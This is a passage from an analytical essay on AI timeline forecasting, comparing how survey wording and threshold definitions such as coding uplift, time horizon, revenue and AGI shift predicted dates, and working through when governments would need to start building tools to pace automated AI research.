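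The form in which participants answered also affected their forecasts. Half named the years by which AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching a milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The median forecast for AI doing every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The forecast for every occupation is 93 years away. This is well beyond the last date the second group usually considered, so it depends partly on the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers.

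*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an even larger effect in an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction. The median estimate was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A question about dates would probably produce a much smaller effect, because very small probabilities are especially hard to estimate.

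Readers can also change the meaning of a threshold when they summarise a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the 2116 date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question explicitly excluded adoption. Anyone who relied on that summary for a simulation would treat 2116 as the date of deployment, when the survey asked only about capability.

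It is unclear whether the gap between tasks and occupations persists. The 2023 survey was still the latest large one in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel can't show whether the gap persists, because its definition of AGI combines tasks with occupations. Under that definition, the AI must be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of a person. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.

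The median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist by this definition before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't moves the date to roughly 2057. That is ten years later than the 2023 date for every task, even though the newer definition leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost more than people. The need to convince half the panel may explain some of the difference, and the two groups of experts may have had different views.

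Other forecasts from 2026 are much earlier. In February, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2033 for an AGI question with four conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which considers the definition poor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. The looser wording may have encouraged early dates, but the forecasters were also different people, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from wording.

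*The Economics of p(doom)* lists five arrival dates for transformative AI, from 2027 to 2047. The latest is the 2023 survey's date for AI that can do every task, another is from Metaculus, and a third is from Cotra's biological anchors model. These sources define the threshold differently, which explains some of the twenty-year spread. Treating all five dates as estimates for the same threshold would mix disagreement about definitions with disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

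Forecasts on a precise question can still be wrong, but the errors can be found quickly. The panel also predicted when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or about seven months at a doubling time of five months. The experts' date was therefore about three years later than the trend implied. Since Todd found that experts had also underestimated the previous eighteen months of progress, their dates for vaguer thresholds may well be too late.

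### Measuring vagueness in months

Thresholds use different units, so it is hard to compare how vague they are. One solution is to convert the vagueness into time. If a quantity grows exponentially, the delay between the lowest and highest plausible thresholds is

log₂(highest / lowest) × doubling time

The calculation again uses uplift minus 1 for the Automated Coder's coding uplift, so thresholds of 20 and 32 differ by only 0.7 doublings. Kokotajlo's range for the time horizon, from one month to 100 years, covers about 10 doublings.

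A transformative threshold can also be based on revenue. *AI Futures Model* extrapolates the leading AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is roughly the size of the world economy, but nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

| Threshold | Lowest and highest values | Doublings | Doubling time | Delay |
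|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 20 and 32 | 0.7 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| AI revenue | $10 trillion and $100 trillion a year | 3.3 | 6 months | 20 months |
| Economic growth in GATE | 20% and 30% a year | 4.4 to 8.9 | 3.5 months | 16 to 31 months |
| Time horizon | 1 month and 100 years | 10 | 4 months | 41 months |
| Training compute | 10^32 and 10^36 operations | 13 | 3.5 months | 47 months |

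The growth row relies on GATE, in which growth can reach the first rate at about 30 percent automation and the second at 50 to 70 percent. On the default automation curve, moving between those levels of automation takes another 1.3 to 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Karnofsky's threshold has no row because historical impact has no unit of measurement, so it can't be doubled.

The delay depends on the growth rule. In the earlier example of an accelerating time horizon, going from one month to 100 years takes 15 months rather than 41, but a modeller who relies on the shorter delay must be confident about the acceleration.

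A precise threshold is also less useful if nobody knows how far away it is. Estimates of current coding uplift range from 1.04 to 4, which shifts the forecast by 31 months, whereas the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon shifts it by only about 15. Uplift's starting point is therefore much less certain, although its threshold is much clearer. Uplift still seems the better choice, because companies could measure its current value more accurately with better studies, whereas no study of today's AI can show what time horizon an Automated Coder will need.

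### A procedure for choosing

The choice is easier when the modeller starts from the decision that the simulation is supposed to inform.

1. Name the consequence that matters, such as unemployment, loss of control over AI research, or faster economic growth.
2. Pick the observable quantity closest to that consequence. If the only good data concern a more distant quantity, say what connects the two.
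3. State the threshold as a range, and convert the width of the range into months.
4. Run the model across the whole range, using the same random draws of growth for each threshold, so that only the threshold changes.
5. Report which results change and which stay the same. If a decision is the same at both ends of the range, there is no need to argue about the exact threshold.
6. Before looking at new data, write down what would count as a crossing, including who measures it, who judges it and how long it has to last.

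The last step is easy to neglect. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting when its milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI development. Its supplementary materials implied the first, but some of the forecasters assumed the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's article on its panel compares AGI with a professional at the 90th percentile in the main text, but with top human performance, a higher bar, in a footnote.

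### A policy that needs three years' notice

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers would go further and favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Suppose governments want the tools for pacing and need three years to build them.

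The consequence that matters here is AI research speeding up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Coding uplift is a reasonable quantity to track, because companies already survey their staff about it. The dangerous point could come well before or after the Automated Coder, so the uplift threshold should have a wide range, for example from 5 to 100. The table shows how many months uplift takes to reach the threshold under three sets of assumptions.

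| Uplift at the threshold | Uplift today 2, doubling time 5 months | Uplift today 1.04, doubling time 5 months | Uplift today 2, doubling time 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33 | 16 |
| 20 | 21 | 44 | 34 |
| 32 | 25 | 48 | 40 |
| 100 | 33 | 56 | 53 |

Kokotajlo's estimates, in the second column, put every threshold less than 36 months away. The tools would be late even if work began immediately, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the decision, even across a twentyfold range. The threshold does matter under the other assumptions. If uplift today is only 1.04, governments can wait eight months before starting work for a threshold of 20, but they are already three months late for a threshold of 5. Better evidence on current uplift could therefore change the decision more easily than further debate about the threshold.

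Governments might prefer to wait for a signal. To have the tools ready when uplift reaches U*, they would have to start when it reaches

1 + (U* − 1) / 2^(N/D)

where N is the notice they need and D is the doubling time, both in months. With three years' notice and a doubling time of five months, the signal for a threshold of 20 is an uplift of 1.13. The METR study of programmers gave estimates from 1.04 to 1.2, so a study of that kind could not reliably tell whether uplift had reached the signal. If it also took six months to collect and check the data, governments would have to start at 1.06, which is even harder to detect.

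A signal is much more useful for a policy that can be put in place quickly. If a company needs six months to strengthen its security and another six to confirm the measurement, it can wait until uplift is about 4.6 before acting. If a policy takes three years, governments have to act on a forecast instead.

The relevant forecast is the chance of finishing in time. Suppose work on the tools starts in January 2027 and takes three years. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 50 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and Halstead gave 60 percent. Kokotajlo's forecast implies almost 90 percent. The chance that the tools would be ready first is then 50 percent on Lifland's forecast, 40 percent on Halstead's and a little over 10 percent on Kokotajlo's. These chances are probably lower now that the forecasters have moved their dates earlier. Finishing a year sooner would raise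 Halstead's figure from 40 to 50 percent. This favours starting early and looking for a faster version of the policy. Even late tools might help, since AI research could keep accelerating for years after the Automated Coder arrives.

The choice of threshold could reverse this advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20 percent overall. If AGI is the threshold, governments could probably wait several years and still be ready. But this definition of AGI requires AI to master almost every kind of office work, which has little to do with whether AI research is getting out of control, so it would be a better threshold for a policy on retraining workers.

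Governments should also agree in advance on what counts as reaching an uplift of 20. They could require a geometric mean of at least 20 in two successive quarterly surveys of a random sample of technical staff at one company, with an outside evaluator checking the individual answers. Both surveys have to use the same question and type of average, unlike Anthropic's two surveys. Staff may still overestimate how much AI helps them, so governments would be wise to compare their answers with timed tasks at least once a year.

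### Several thresholds, or none

A simulation that informs several decisions probably needs several thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 70 percent chance that AI's impact would at least match electricity's by 2040, but only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. They evidently expect AI to have large effects well before it can outperform most professionals, so a single date for "transformative AI" would be badly wrong for at least one of these milestones.

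The same approach works for harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters answered many of the questions for specific scenarios of AI progress, so readers can estimate part of the extra risk from rapid progress. A simulation can report the hazard at each level of capability to show where most of the danger lies.

In each run, all the crossing dates should come from the same capability path. Drawing them separately would produce some impossible runs, as it would for the requirement and the gap in the Full Takeoff Model. It would also make the time between crossings look more variable than it is, because fast growth normally brings all the dates forward.

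Using several thresholds also makes it easier for people to cite whichever date suits them, such as the latest for a minister who dislikes a policy or the earliest for a campaigner. Matching each threshold to a decision before running the model reduces this problem, although it can't stop people from quoting the results selectively.

There is also a good case for having no threshold. If effects build up gradually, a simulation can report their size in each year, with the uncertainty. This avoids arguments over definitions and doesn't imply that everything changes on one date. It is probably the best choice for a study of long-run growth or employment.

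Decision-makers still need to know when to act. In the earlier ramp example, an official who needs three years' notice must start after 1.8 years to be ready when AI's effect reaches 10 percent of its final size, after 6.2 years for 50 percent, and after 10.6 years for 90 percent. If the modeller leaves out the threshold, the official has to choose among these dates, and even an official who knows the policy well may need the modeller's help to judge how wrong the curve could be.
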